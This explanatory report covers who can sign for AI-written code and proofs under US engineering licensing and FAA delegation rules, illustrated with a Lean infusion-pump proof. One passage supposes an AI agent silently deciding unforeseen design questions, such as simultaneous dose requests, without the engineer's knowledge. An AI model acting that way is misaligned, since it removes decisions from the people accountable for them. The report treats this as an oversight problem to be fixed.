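# Accountable human sign-off on code and proofs that no human wrote

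## Who signs for software, and what changes when a machine writes it

Sign-off is a named person's recorded statement that a piece of work meets stated requirements. Others have a right to rely on that statement. The person who makes it is the signer, whatever their job title. Civil engineers have long worked this way. An engineer stamps the drawings for a bridge, and the contractor and the city rely on the stamp instead of redoing the calculations. A few regulated fields, such as aviation and railway signaling, apply the practice to software, but most of the software industry does not.

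Until recently, the person who signed for software had written it, supervised the people who wrote it, or could at least question them. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step work with tools, now write, run and correct code. Some also write a mathematical proof that the code does what it should. A person may still sign the result, even if no person wrote any of it.

### Code, specification and proof

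A specification states precisely what a program must do, and people test the program or prove it correct against that statement. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument that the program meets its specification, with software checking every step. The example below contains a program, its specification and a proof for an imaginary infusion pump that must never exceed a set dose. It is written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs.

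```
def dose (request limit : Nat) : Nat :=
  if request ≤ limit then request else limit

theorem dose_safe (request limit : Nat) :
    dose request limit ≤ limit := by
  unfold dose
  split <;> omega
```

The first two lines are the code. They take a requested dose and a limit, both whole numbers, and return the request if it is within the limit and the limit otherwise. The specification is `dose request limit ≤ limit`, which means the pump never gives more than the limit. The last two lines are the proof. They unfold the definition, split it into its two cases and pass both to `omega`, a procedure that settles simple arithmetic. In the first case, the output is the request, which is within the limit. In the second, the output is the limit itself. The theorem covers every pair of numbers, whereas a tester could try a million pairs and still leave others unchecked.

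A proof checker accepts or rejects such a proof, and its small trusted core is called the kernel. `omega` is outside the kernel. It searches for an argument, which the kernel then checks, so a bug in `omega` can make a good proof fail but cannot get a false one accepted. The same holds if an AI agent wrote the proof. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who moved from proving programs to testing them, says the main reason for optimism about combining AI with proof checking is that nobody has to trust the AI model, because a checker with no AI in it verifies the output.

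Proofs of this kind used to be rare because they took so much work. Donaldson cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof. When the team later added one feature, re-verifying the code took about a person-year. In Donaldson's experience, the AI models of late 2025 were a large improvement, enough that projects that once took exceptional effort might soon become ordinary.

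Even a correct proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything the proof does not establish but that must be right for its conclusion to hold in practice. The kernel must be sound, the compiler must translate the code faithfully into machine instructions, and the chip must execute them as its manual describes. The pump example has a further gap, because Lean's whole numbers can grow without limit, unlike those in a real pump's processor. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, includes the compiler in the trusted base for proofs about source code, and notes that the big production compilers contain large unverified parts that regularly produce wrong machine code.

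Software can also go wrong when the kernel and compiler are perfect. If the second line of the program is replaced with a plain `0`, the pump never delivers any drug, but the specification still holds because zero is within any limit, and an equally short proof goes through. A wrong specification like this one differs from what people intended, so correct proofs exist for unsuitable code. Adding a requirement that the dose equal the request whenever the request is within the limit would fix this, but neither requirement settles whether the numbers are in milligrams or micrograms, or whether the limit suits the patient.

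### What a signature can carry

For signed work, it helps to distinguish between "responsible", "accountable" and "liable", which people often use as synonyms. Responsibility is the duty to do the work competently. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify it afterwards to someone with a right to ask, such as a licensing board or an accident inquiry. Liability is exposure to consequences such as damages, a fine or the loss of a license.

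In a one-person firm all of this falls on the same engineer, but in a larger company it usually does not. Suppose the pump with the `0` in it reaches a hospital. The programmer was responsible for that line, the manager who signed the release has to explain to the inquiry why nobody noticed, and the manufacturer pays the damages.

An AI agent in the programmer's place can do the same work, perhaps better. But no licensing board can summon it and no court can make it pay, so accountability and liability have to rest with people or companies. The signer is the obvious candidate, but may know less about the code than the manager in the example, who could at least have asked the programmer.

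A handwritten or stamped signature differs from a digital one, which is a cryptographic mark on a file, but the two are easy to confuse when someone signs software. Kainan and Hershman (2026) explain in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid digital signature shows that a particular configured signer produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but does not establish that the contents are true or include every relevant fact. A build server can sign thousands of files a day without any person vouching for their contents.

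### Who signs now

Three kinds of formal signer come up most often where the law or a regulator cares about the answer.

US state boards license professional engineers, who seal engineering documents with their stamp and signature. Engineers may seal only work done in their responsible charge, meaning under their direct control and personal supervision.

A designated engineering representative (DER) is an engineer whom the US Federal Aviation Administration appoints to approve technical data on its behalf, or to recommend that the agency approve it. The DER signs a compliance finding, a determination that the submitted data shows a design meets a named regulation.

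An independent safety assessor (ISA) is a person or body, separate from the developer, that judges whether the developer's evidence for a system's safety is adequate. The assessor does not design the system. Railway signaling is a typical setting for this work.

Most software, such as a web browser or a payroll system, can legally be released without anyone signing for it. Many companies still require a colleague to approve each change before it joins the main codebase. That approval records a name and a date, but seldom the requirements the colleague judged the change against, and without those it falls short of sign-off.

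The United States did try to license software engineers. Texas became the first state to do so in 1998, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). At first, applicants could qualify on experience alone. Texas ended that option in 2006, and for the next seven years applicants had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. Meanwhile, the society, the Texas board and two groups within IEEE, the institute for electrical and computing engineers, developed a software engineering exam. NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, first offered it in 2013.

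Hardly anyone came. Five sittings drew 81 candidates in all, and in April 2017 the exam had 15 first-time takers, against 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice running, and in February 2018 its board decided to end this one after the sitting of April 2019. (The figure of 81 apparently leaves out the last two sittings; 19 people had registered for the one in April 2018.)

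The low numbers are probably a poor measure of how many people could have passed. Candidates first had to pass a general exam in engineering fundamentals, and IEEE-USA InSight observed that many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it. Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, told NSPE that it is tough to get people to take the exam if the boards do not regulate software engineering. Engineers have little reason to get a license unless some work requires one, and almost no software work did. IEEE-USA InSight pointed the remaining candidates to the computer engineering exam, which includes some software design under the heading of embedded systems. So an engineer who seals software today has most likely qualified through an exam in a neighboring field.

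### Degrees of machine authorship

"AI wrote it" can describe quite different situations, and a signer's position differs a lot between them.

In the mildest case, the AI drafts and a person edits. A programmer accepts a suggested function, renames things, rewrites the part that looks odd and discards the rest. The programmer has then read the code closely enough to defend most of it, much as a lawyer can defend a contract that began as a template.

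With more automation, an AI agent writes the whole change, and a person reviews it and decides whether to accept it. The formal process is the same one colleagues already used to check each other's work, but the reviewer is now the only person who has looked at the code.

In the most extreme arrangement, an AI agent writes the code, the specification and the proof, while a person explains in ordinary language what the software is for and may never open a file. Under Hickey's proposal, agents also write all three, but engineers review the specification and stop reading code and proofs. Auditing 5,000 lines of machine-written code for subtle faults is slow, exhausting and error-prone, whereas the matching specification might run to 25 lines. Hickey estimates a saving of more than 90% in human review attention, but nobody has yet measured it, and parts of the design exist only as proposals.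 The extra computing cost has been measured. On five software components, asking an agent to specify and verify its own code raised the cost every time, by a factor of less than three overall and less than 1.4 on three of the five. That test used one model and three runs per condition, so it is a small basis for a general claim, but it does suggest that cost alone will not keep this way of working rare.

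### How much of the code AI writes

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it (Kainan and Hershman). The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai also said that engineers now supervise autonomous teams of agents, whereas they used to type prompts one at a time.

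Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is further along. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's production systems, up from low single digits in February 2025, and that one engineer there had not written a line of code in five months. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. For sign-off, this increase in volume may matter more than the share Claude writes, because an engineer who still meant to read everything would have about eight times as much to read.

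The share is lower outside the AI companies, and harder to measure. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examined contributions to a million open-source repositories and found AI agents credited as co-authors on 10% of them in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. That method would miss contributors who used an agent without crediting it. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which reports the survey, concludes that no one has yet measured the share for the whole industry.

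These numbers measure different things (new code at one firm, merged code at another, credited contributions, people's own estimates), so it would be a mistake to average them or treat them as a single trend. They are also less useful to a signer than they seem, because "AI-generated" covers everything from a draft that someone reworked to a change that someone approved with little scrutiny. None of the figures gives the share of code that arrived with a specification and a proof.

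### An author nobody can question

Kainan and Hershman, who work for JFrog, a company that sells software delivery tools, argue that the usual controls on code all assume its author will still be around to answer questions. Each change carries a person's name, so a reviewer, or an auditor a year later, can ask that person what they did and why. Once an agent's session ends, there is no one to ask, and running the same request again doesn't solve the problem because the agent may take a different path. Kainan and Hershman propose signed logs of what each agent did. JFrog would be well placed to sell something similar, but their observation about missing authors holds regardless of the product.

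It is unclear how much the lack of a human author matters when there is a proof. On Donaldson's view it is no loss, at least for the question of whether the code meets its specification, because the kernel has checked that and the author's account would add nothing. That seems right, but an inquiry would mostly ask the maker of the pump other questions, such as why this limit was chosen, who decided that the numbers were in milligrams, and whether anyone considered a pump that delivers nothing. A human author could answer these questions or admit to not having thought about them. When an agent wrote the code, the questions go to the signer.

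Anyone who signs for software that no person wrote, or relies on such a signature, needs to know what the signer can check and whether checking that much is enough to make the signer accountable for the rest.

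## Signing as the licensed engineer in charge of the work

Professional engineers who seal a document assert, above all, that they controlled the work while it was under way. That claim is awkward to make about software that AI agents produced. A machine-checked proof is strong evidence about the finished program, but it doesn't show who directed the work, which is what US licensing rules are largely about.

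### What the seal certifies

Each state writes its own licensing law, and NCEES, the council of state boards, publishes templates for them. The short definition of responsible charge, as direct control and personal supervision, comes from NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), and the detail is in NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023). By sealing, signing and dating a final document, an engineer certifies having done the work or having had responsible charge of it. Responsible charge has four conditions, and the engineer must meet and document all of them:

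- The client made the request directly to the engineer or to someone at the engineer's firm.
- The engineer supervised the preparation of the documents and had input into them before they were complete.
- The engineer reviewed the final documents.
- The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes to the final documents, and made them.

Engineers may also seal only work within their competence, and only documents that conform to accepted engineering standards and safeguard the public. An engineer who seals a document is therefore making a claim about its quality, but not guaranteeing that it is free of mistakes.

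Under the template rules, a successor can take responsible charge if the original engineer is no longer available, but must perform all the professional services, including developing the design criteria, doing the calculations and researching the applicable codes. The successor can reuse only non-professional work, such as drafting, and it must accurately reflect what the successor has done.

The Model Law's definition of engineering is broad enough to cover software. It includes the design of products, machines, processes and systems that could affect public health or safety, which would include the controller of an infusion pump. But a pump manufacturer would seldom need a seal, because many states exempt a manufacturer's employees from licensing. Whether software needs a seal matters more for an engineer who sells a service to the public, such as designing the controls for a town's water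 treatment plant.

### Reviewing work after someone else has finished it

The National Society of Professional Engineers is a membership body, so its opinions guide engineers but do not bind the state boards. The society expects an engineer in responsible charge to take an active part "from conception to completion", and to make the engineering decisions personally or supervise and control the people who make them. By this standard, an engineer who had no part in the design and only reviewed the documents afterwards was not in responsible charge.

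The society has changed its mind about this more than once. In Case 86-2, its Board of Ethical Review considered the chief engineer of a large firm, who sealed plans that his staff had prepared. He had helped set the concept and design requirements, and he answered technical questions. But the firm had too many projects for him to check each design in detail, and he trusted the people he had hired. The board found it unethical for him to seal the plans. It read "direction and control" so literally that he would have had to perform every task himself to meet the standard.

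Many engineers objected that the profession didn't work that way, and the board relaxed its position in 1990, when it considered computer-aided drafting. In Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, it decided that engineers could seal plans that they or their staff had produced with drafting software, as long as they checked the plans "in some detail". It added that it would now decide the chief engineer's case the same way. It reasoned that a code of ethics has to reflect how engineers practice and should not hold them to an impossible standard.

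The current position statement dates from a 2019 revision, and NSPE's *BER Case 20-02* observes that it "goes further" than the 1990 ruling. The standard has thus moved toward ordinary practice and then away from it. If agents come to write most engineering software, someone will surely make the 1990 argument again. But *BER Case 20-02* also warns that good experience with a system can tempt an engineer to adopt a solution that the engineer has "neither prepared nor fully understands".

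Some states require the engineer to be involved continuously. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires a continuous process of examination, evaluation, communication and direction throughout the development of the work. Other states accept a review at the end if another licensee prepared the work. Utah's rule, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets an engineer seal plans prepared by another licensed engineer or architect after thoroughly reviewing them and making any necessary corrections. The Alabama Administrative Code's *Seal On Documents* has a similar provision. Both provisions work because a licensed person took responsibility for the original. An AI agent holds no license, so an engineer can't use either provision to seal what an agent prepared.

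### North Carolina's tests

North Carolina has gone further than most in spelling out what an engineer in responsible charge has to know. Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, explains the rule that took effect that May. Tripp is the state board's lawyer. The engineer needs "full professional knowledge of and control over the work", and has to do the following:

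- have and use the authority to change, reject or approve the work, both in progress and at the end;
- know personally what the work is for, and its limits and special requirements;
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, in enough detail to show proficiency;
- accept full responsibility for the work.

The engineer bears the burden of demonstrating all this, so a board that doubts a seal does not have to show that the engineer was absent. The engineer must keep the calculations, specifications and other records that support the claim.

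The third duty is the difficult one for agent-written software. It concerns decisions, so an engineer can't meet it by citing a proof. If someone on the board asks why the pump rounds a dose down when the request falls between two steps of the motor, the engineer can truthfully say that the proof checker accepted it, but that doesn't answer the question. The fourth duty covers details that the engineer left to others. It was at issue when Missouri revoked two engineers' licenses over the 1981 collapse of the Hyatt Regency walkways.

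The older version of the rule allowed engineers to take responsible charge only of work by their own employees. The new version drops the word "employee" so that they can also take charge of work by subcontractors and other outsiders. The board presumably had people in mind, but the change also removes an obstacle to taking charge of an AI agent's work, since nobody could have called the agent an employee.

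Tripp also reprints a ten-question test from a former board member, Stacey A. Smith. It asks whether the engineer can require changes to the work and has readily accessible contact with whoever is doing it, and an engineer would probably do better on both with an agent than with a busy subcontractor. Other questions fit agents badly. One asks whether the engineer trained the individuals, and no engineer who uses a commercial model did. Another asks about familiarity with their capabilities and methods, which is hard to maintain when a new model arrives every few months. The hardest is whether the engineer spent enough time, while the work was going on, to understand the details. Agents can finish in an afternoon what would take a team weeks, but the engineer doesn't understand the work any faster.

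### The society's case on AI

NSPE's ethics board considered AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which the society announced in *PE Matters* (2025). Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, has to write a report for Client W on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data from a site that A has observed for more than a year. A also has to prepare plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure there. A's mentor, who used to check A's drafts, has just retired, so A turns to AI for help with both tasks.

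For the report, A feeds the client's information into an AI program and gets a first draft after a few prompts. A then checks the key facts against professional journals, searches for the phrasing online in case the program has copied it, and makes small edits. The report goes to the client as a draft, but with A's seal on it.

For the plans, A uses an AI drafting tool that is new to the market and to A. A gives the output a cursory review and adjusts some elements to suit the site. A does not mention AI to the client for either the report or the plans. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people had written it. The plans' dimensions don't line up, and the plans lack key safety features that local regulations require.

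The board found that the report remained under A's direction and control, because A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly. But it faulted A for putting the client's private information into an open AI program without permission, which the board thought amounted to publishing that information, and for leaving out technical citations. On the plans, the board found nothing wrong with using the tool, but it concluded that A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans and handing them over.

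In both jobs, A supplied the information and the AI produced the draft. The main difference was how carefully A checked the result. Relying on that difference is in tension with the position statement, which the board quotes in this case and under which reviewing work after it is prepared is not enough. The board could have resolved this by pointing out that A had studied the site for a year and chosen what to give the AI, and so was involved well before the review, but it didn't. The case suggests that the board gives more weight to thorough checking than the position statement implies. But it is only one case, and the carelessly checked document was also the one with errors. The board didn't have to decide about correct plans that A had barely checked, although its reasoning would condemn those too.

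The board is inconsistent on disclosure. In its discussion, it says that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents, "warranting disclosure" under the duty to credit the work of others. It then concludes that A had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract required it, but advises engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant part. The conclusion probably carries more weight because it is the formal answer to the question. Even so, an engineer sealing a program that agents wrote from end to end would be unwise to rely on it, since telling the client takes little effort and the client may well find out anyway.

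#### The comparison with an intern

The case twice compares AI with an engineering intern. A checked the report much as A would have checked an intern's draft, which counted in A's favor. For the plans, the board said A should have treated the AI like an intern by outlining the guidelines and constraints for a solution, challenging the result, and accepting it only after understanding it and finding that it met professional standards.

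Comparing an AI agent to an intern is useful because engineers have always sealed work that juniors prepared, without being expected to redraw every line. It also places the engineer's first contribution before there is anything to review. But it depends on the engineer being more capable than whoever prepared the work. An engineer can follow an intern's calculation and could have done it unaided, whereas an agent may return a proof that the engineer could not have written and cannot read. The comparison doesn't help in that case, because no sensible firm has an intern whose work the supervisor can't follow. The board itself observes that AI cannot replicate the critical discussion and mentorship that surround human work.

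### What the boards have said about AI

The Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993) makes engineers responsible for the results of any software they use, so it covers current AI models even though it predates them. The one-sentence rule does not specify what engineers should do to justify taking that responsibility.

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool. Engineers should review its output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles, work only in fields they already know, and be careful with client data. They are responsible for whatever they seal. The board decided that its existing rules were adequate.

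North Carolina's approach is much stricter. The state licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (July 2025) apply the state's tests for responsible charge to AI and add further requirements. Engineers must oversee all the data that goes into the AI and keep records of inputs, processing methods, assessments of the tool and validation. They must also be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

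That last demand is reasonable for a short report or a beam calculation, but it could be impractical for verified software, because hardly any engineer working alone could reproduce a proof the size of seL4's. Overseeing the inputs is also difficult, because an agent decides for itself which files and manuals to read as it works.

NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) reports that the state boards collectively adopted a position statement on AI, number 6.10, in August 2025. The statement describes AI as a tool that assists professional judgment and does not replace it. Under it, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility, oversee and validate all critical processes, and independently check an AI's output before using it. They should also be able to verify the results, with documentation of the methods, data sources and assumptions. A proof checker is unusually well suited to the independent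 checks, but it does not help with the assumptions, which someone still has to write down and defend.

A position statement of this kind has no legal force until a state adopts it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a January letter to the state's engineers, shares statement 6.10 "for your awareness and consideration" and notes that Idaho has not adopted it into law or rule. The board expects further guidance or regulation in the coming years.

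Zana Raybon, executive director of the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (FBPE), wonders whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something that an algorithm produced. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025) is certain that under the law only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility, but she writes that the state's framework wasn't built for the changes AI brings. Florida does not seem to have acted on this yet. The changes in FBPE's *Recent Updates to Florida Engineering Rules* (2026) concern experience, education and special inspectors of buildings.

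Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, offers a framework for investigators in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026). She is a doctoral candidate in structural engineering with long experience in construction, but not a licensed engineer, and the newsletter notes that its articles do not necessarily reflect NCEES policy. She thinks investigators should go beyond whether an engineer used AI and ask whether it was the right tool, and whether the engineer used it properly, under suitable oversight, and accepted full responsibility for the output. She recommends that firms start by using AI for scheduling and correspondence, well away from anything that carries a seal. Her motto is "supervise your intern, monitor your AI". The difference in verbs may be only stylistic, but monitoring is weaker than the personal supervision in the definition of responsible charge.

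#### The 2026 proposals

NCEES had 96 motions to consider at its annual meeting in August 2026. The list in NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) identifies none of them as about AI, although many entries give only the number of a rule. One motion would change the Model Law's definition of a seal, which is currently "a symbol, image, or list of information" and does not say what a seal means. The proposed text, in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), would add that the seal represents that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document".

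That would be an improvement, but the wording is odd. The law defines the term "responsible charge", which applies to the work. An engineer might be said to control a document because no one else can alter the file, even if they never controlled the work behind it. The drafters probably didn't intend that distinction. Approval in August would only have sent the wording to a drafting committee, with another vote to follow.

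Fraud prompted the change. State boards have reported more forged seals, some copied from real engineers and some invented, and more online brokers who sell "sealed" work. Lance Kinney, who chairs the NCEES licensure committee and also signed the Texas opinion on AI, gave the committee a presentation on rethinking the purpose of sealing. One possibility is to replace the image of a stamp with the kind of digital authentication that banks use. This would help a client establish that a real engineer sealed the file, but not what the engineer did before sealing it.

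In the United Kingdom, engineers do not seal documents. The Engineering Council, which now has a mutual recognition agreement with NCEES, regulates the title of chartered engineer. UK law protects that title but lets people without it do engineering work, except in a few areas such as the inspection of large reservoirs. An engineer there who vouches for agent-written software is bound by a professional code, a contract and the law of negligence, but does not first have to meet a general test of responsible charge.

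### Sealing a program that agents wrote

Suppose agents write the code, specification and proof for the infusion pump, and a licensed engineer then receives the finished package, reads the specification, runs the proof checker and finds nothing wrong. Under the NCEES template, the engineer still may not seal the package, however good the proof is, because the engineer had no input before the work was complete. NSPE's position statement and North Carolina's rule lead to the same result.

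An engineer could try to proceed as a successor does, by drawing up new design criteria, redoing the calculations, checking the applicable codes and correcting the agents' specification to match. A board might not accept the analogy, because the template is written for an engineer who takes over from another licensed engineer. Redoing the work would also remove most of the saving from using agents.

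Involving the engineer from the beginning is more promising, and setting the requirements is the act that most plausibly counts as being in charge of the work. The engineer decides how the dose depends on the request and the limit, which units they are in, and what the pump does if a sensor fails. One of North Carolina's ten questions is whether the engineer obtains or sets the criteria, and the guidelines and constraints in NSPE's intern comparison are also requirements. The requirements have to be specific, because someone who only types "write a safe pump controller" leaves these decisions to the agent.

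Constraining the design also counts as input before completion. The engineer might require a mechanical cutoff that works without the software, or forbid updates while a patient is connected. These are ordinary engineering decisions, and an engineer who made them can explain them.

Choosing the checks is weaker evidence of involvement, because a person can choose excellent checks for a design he or she had no hand in. Outside inspectors routinely do so without being in responsible charge. The engineer's decisions about which properties need proof, which proof checker to use, and what tests to run on the physical pump still matter a great deal for safety, and they answer North Carolina's question about procedures that assure control.

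The agent may also have to make decisions that nobody foresaw. For example, two dose requests might arrive within the same second, and if the requirements don't cover this, the agent picks a rule. The theorem about the limit may still be provable. But under NSPE's statement, the engineer must either make such a decision or control whoever makes it, and here the engineer doesn't know about it. One remedy is to have agents stop, or at least report, whenever they fill a gap in the requirements, so that the engineer can approve or overrule each choice. This would slow the work, but an engineer who had ruled on forty such choices would have a much better claim to responsible charge than one who skimmed all the code on the last day.

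#### The strict and the permissive reading

It can reasonably be argued that nobody may seal this program. The State of Georgia allows engineers to seal only work prepared by them or by an individual in their employ, which an agent is not. It also expects them to interact daily with anyone unlicensed who worked on it. Utah and Alabama accept a final review only when another licensee did the work. The underlying principle appears in an older rule, the Wisconsin Administrative Code's *A-E 4* (1975), under which responsible charge does not include "delegation of any decision requiring professional judgement". On this reading, if agents made such decisions, no engineer made them, and a seal would certify something untrue.

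The permissive argument is that AI is a tool, and people who use a tool do the work themselves. The engineer therefore prepared the program, just as an engineer with a calculator prepares a calculation. On this view, Georgia's rule is no obstacle. North Carolina's rule, *21 N.C. Admin. Code 56.1101* (1976), makes it misconduct to seal work "done by another individual" without responsible charge of it, but software is not another individual. The engineer then only has to be competent, direct the tool and check the result properly.

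The permissive reading is closer to what regulators have written. Texas, North Carolina, NCEES and NSPE's ethics board all allow engineers to use AI in work they seal. The strict reading would also rule out an established practice, since structural engineers have long sealed designs that rely on software whose inner workings they never inspected.

The permissive reading also needs limits, because otherwise pressing a button would count as responsible charge. NSPE's board considered a similar problem in Case 98-3, which it cites in its AI case. An engineer had bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking, and began offering design services in a field he did not know. The board found this unethical because technology must not replace engineering judgment. None of the guidance on AI discusses agents that write an entire program, or a program that comes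 with a proof, so an engineer has to work out by analogy where the limit lies.

The proof strengthens the permissive case in one respect. Engineers have never had to redo the drafting, only the professional part of the work. If the specification captures everything that matters about the pump, choosing between two programs that satisfy it is arguably a kind of drafting, and the engineer can concentrate on the specification. But as the pump that delivers nothing shows, a specification can omit something that matters, and the agent's choice between two programs may then be a medical decision.

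An engineer in Texas who set detailed requirements, approved the specification, ruled on the agents' choices and reviewed the result could probably seal the program and defend doing so. In Georgia, the same engineer would need the board to accept that the agents were tools. In North Carolina, the answer would depend largely on what it means to reproduce an output without AI. The pump's proof is two lines long, and a competent engineer could learn to write it by hand. For a large program, the engineer might argue that rerunning the proof checker reproduces the result without AI, but the rerun only confirms a proof the agents found. Tripp invites licensees to bring questions about the rules to the board's counsel, and this would be a good one to ask before the agents start work.

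## Signing as a designated representative or independent safety assessor

Neither a designated engineering representative nor an independent safety assessor has to show responsible charge of the work. Both judge evidence that other people have collected. It still matters to them if an AI agent wrote the software, because part of their confidence has always come from being able to question the people who produced the evidence and look up their qualifications.

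### How an engineer becomes a DER

The FAA can't examine every drawing and test report for every aircraft, so federal law lets it delegate some of this work to private individuals. *Representatives of the Administrator* (14 CFR Part 183) lists nine kinds of designated engineering representative (DER) in section 183.29, including structural engineers, propeller engineers and flight test pilots. Within limits that the FAA sets, most may approve engineering information in their field once they determine that it complies with the regulations. None of the nine kinds is for software, so a DER who signs for a flight control program usually does so as a specialist in aircraft systems and equipment.

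Applicants send the FAA a written statement of their qualifications. The FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017) calls the designation a privilege that even qualified engineers are not entitled to.

A company DER works for the developer and may approve only that company's data, whereas a consultant DER can work for any client. Some engineers hold both appointments. The company DER's position is more awkward because the employer wants the aircraft certified. The handbook therefore requires the employer to give the DER independence and enough time. Nobody may press a DER to approve data that doesn't comply, or that the DER hasn't had time to review, and DERs must report anyone who tries. The rule about time will matter more if agents can produce in days what used to take a department months.

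Some DERs may only recommend approval, to the FAA or to another DER, but the handbook requires the same determination of compliance for a recommendation as for an approval. A fully authorized DER can't use a recommendation to avoid a hard decision. If something about the data is troubling, the DER has to contact the FAA, and if the agency agrees to make the finding itself, the DER explains why in writing.

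### What the DER's form states

DERs can approve technical data only by signing FAA Form 8110-3. By signing, the DER states that the listed data "have been examined in accordance with established procedures and found to comply" with the listed requirements. The DER identifies every document by number, date and revision, and every regulation by paragraph. An entry such as "Structural regulations" would be too vague. If the approval covers only part of the design, the DER has to make that clear on the form. One of the handbook's examples is "This approval covers electrical details only."

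The handbook's sample form for software lists two documents, a plan for getting the software certified and a plan for controlling its versions. According to the sample, they provide evidence of a development process under DO-178B, the aviation industry's guidance on airborne software (replaced by DO-178C in 2011). The guidance sorts software into levels by how bad a failure would be, with level A for failures that could be catastrophic. The sample also states that the process isn't complete until someone approves the accomplishment summary, in which the developer reports what it actually did.

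The DER who signs this form vouches for evidence about a process and does not state that the program is correct. A machine-checked proof would be part of that evidence. It could replace some of the testing evidence, but the plans would still have to explain who does what and how the developer controls changes.

A DER's authority is also narrow. A DER approves data, and the FAA decides whether to certify the aircraft. DERs may not interpret regulations, grant exemptions, or accept an alternative to a rule as equally safe. A DER who thinks a proof is better than the tests a regulation calls for can't accept the proof instead on their own authority.

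### How much the DER has to read

A DER must not sign until all the supporting data is "available, understood, and has been identified on the form". Understanding the data is the most demanding of these requirements. The handbook allows DERs to use as many experienced engineers as they need to evaluate the data, but the DER who signs accepts responsibility for the approval. A DER who can't follow a proof could therefore bring in someone who can, though it would be a stretch to read "experienced engineers" as including another AI model.

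A draft of the next edition of the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook*, Order 8110.37G, would require DERs to "completely review all pertinent data", regardless of the applicant's experience and good record. FAA staff, by contrast, may choose how much of a submission to review, from a cursory look to a complete evaluation, partly according to their confidence in the applicant. Under this wording, an agent's success on ten earlier projects would not allow a DER to skim its work.

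The 2025 draft leaves its effective date blank, and the FAA doesn't appear to have issued it, so the 2017 handbook is probably still in force. The draft also leaves open what counts as pertinent. On the sample software form, the DER approves two plans, and it's hard to argue that every line of source code is pertinent to a plan. That argument is easier to make for the accomplishment summary, because its claims are about the finished program.

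A signature is difficult to undo because, according to the handbook, there is no official procedure for rescinding a submitted form. If a DER finds an error while the project is still open, the DER works with the applicant and the FAA to correct it. After the certificate is issued, the DER must notify the FAA office that manages it. If a repair has already been made to an aircraft, the only formal remedy is an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that only the FAA can issue, and only for an unsafe condition.

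A DER's designation is much easier to end than an engineer's license, which a board normally can't take away without proving misconduct. Under eCFR's *Subpart B—Certification of Representatives*, an online version of the rules as they stood in July 2026, a designation ends on its expiration date, at the DER's own request, or when a company DER leaves the employer who recommended the appointment. The FAA can also end it because the DER has not performed properly, because the agency no longer needs the help, or "for any reason the Administrator considers appropriate".

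### Whether company delegations are replacing DERs

The FAA also delegates to organizations. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit of a company's own staff makes findings for the FAA, and the company has primary responsibility for overseeing the unit. The consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions warns in *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???* that this arrangement may eliminate DERs. The piece reprints an October 2025 article by Gary Leff, who writes that the FAA is phasing DERs out.

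The order that alarmed them is the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), Order 8100.15C, which dates from October 1, 2025, and is active. Leff quotes its expectation that applicants will "significantly reduce the number of individual designees" doing the work for which they want an ODA. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from the trade association NATA, quotes the order's statement that managing organizations is "more efficient" than managing many individuals.

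But the sentence Leff quotes is about companies that apply for an ODA and doesn't call for abolishing DERs. The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2024) says that moving designees into ODAs is not the long-term goal, although it acknowledges that the number of individual designees is falling. The FAQ predates the order, so it isn't conclusive. However, in November 2025, after the order took effect, the FAA (2025) invited comments on a draft change to its policy on managing individual designees, which it would have had little reason to revise if it were about to get rid of them. The number of DERs will probably fall, mostly at large manufacturers, and consultants will continue to serve smaller firms.

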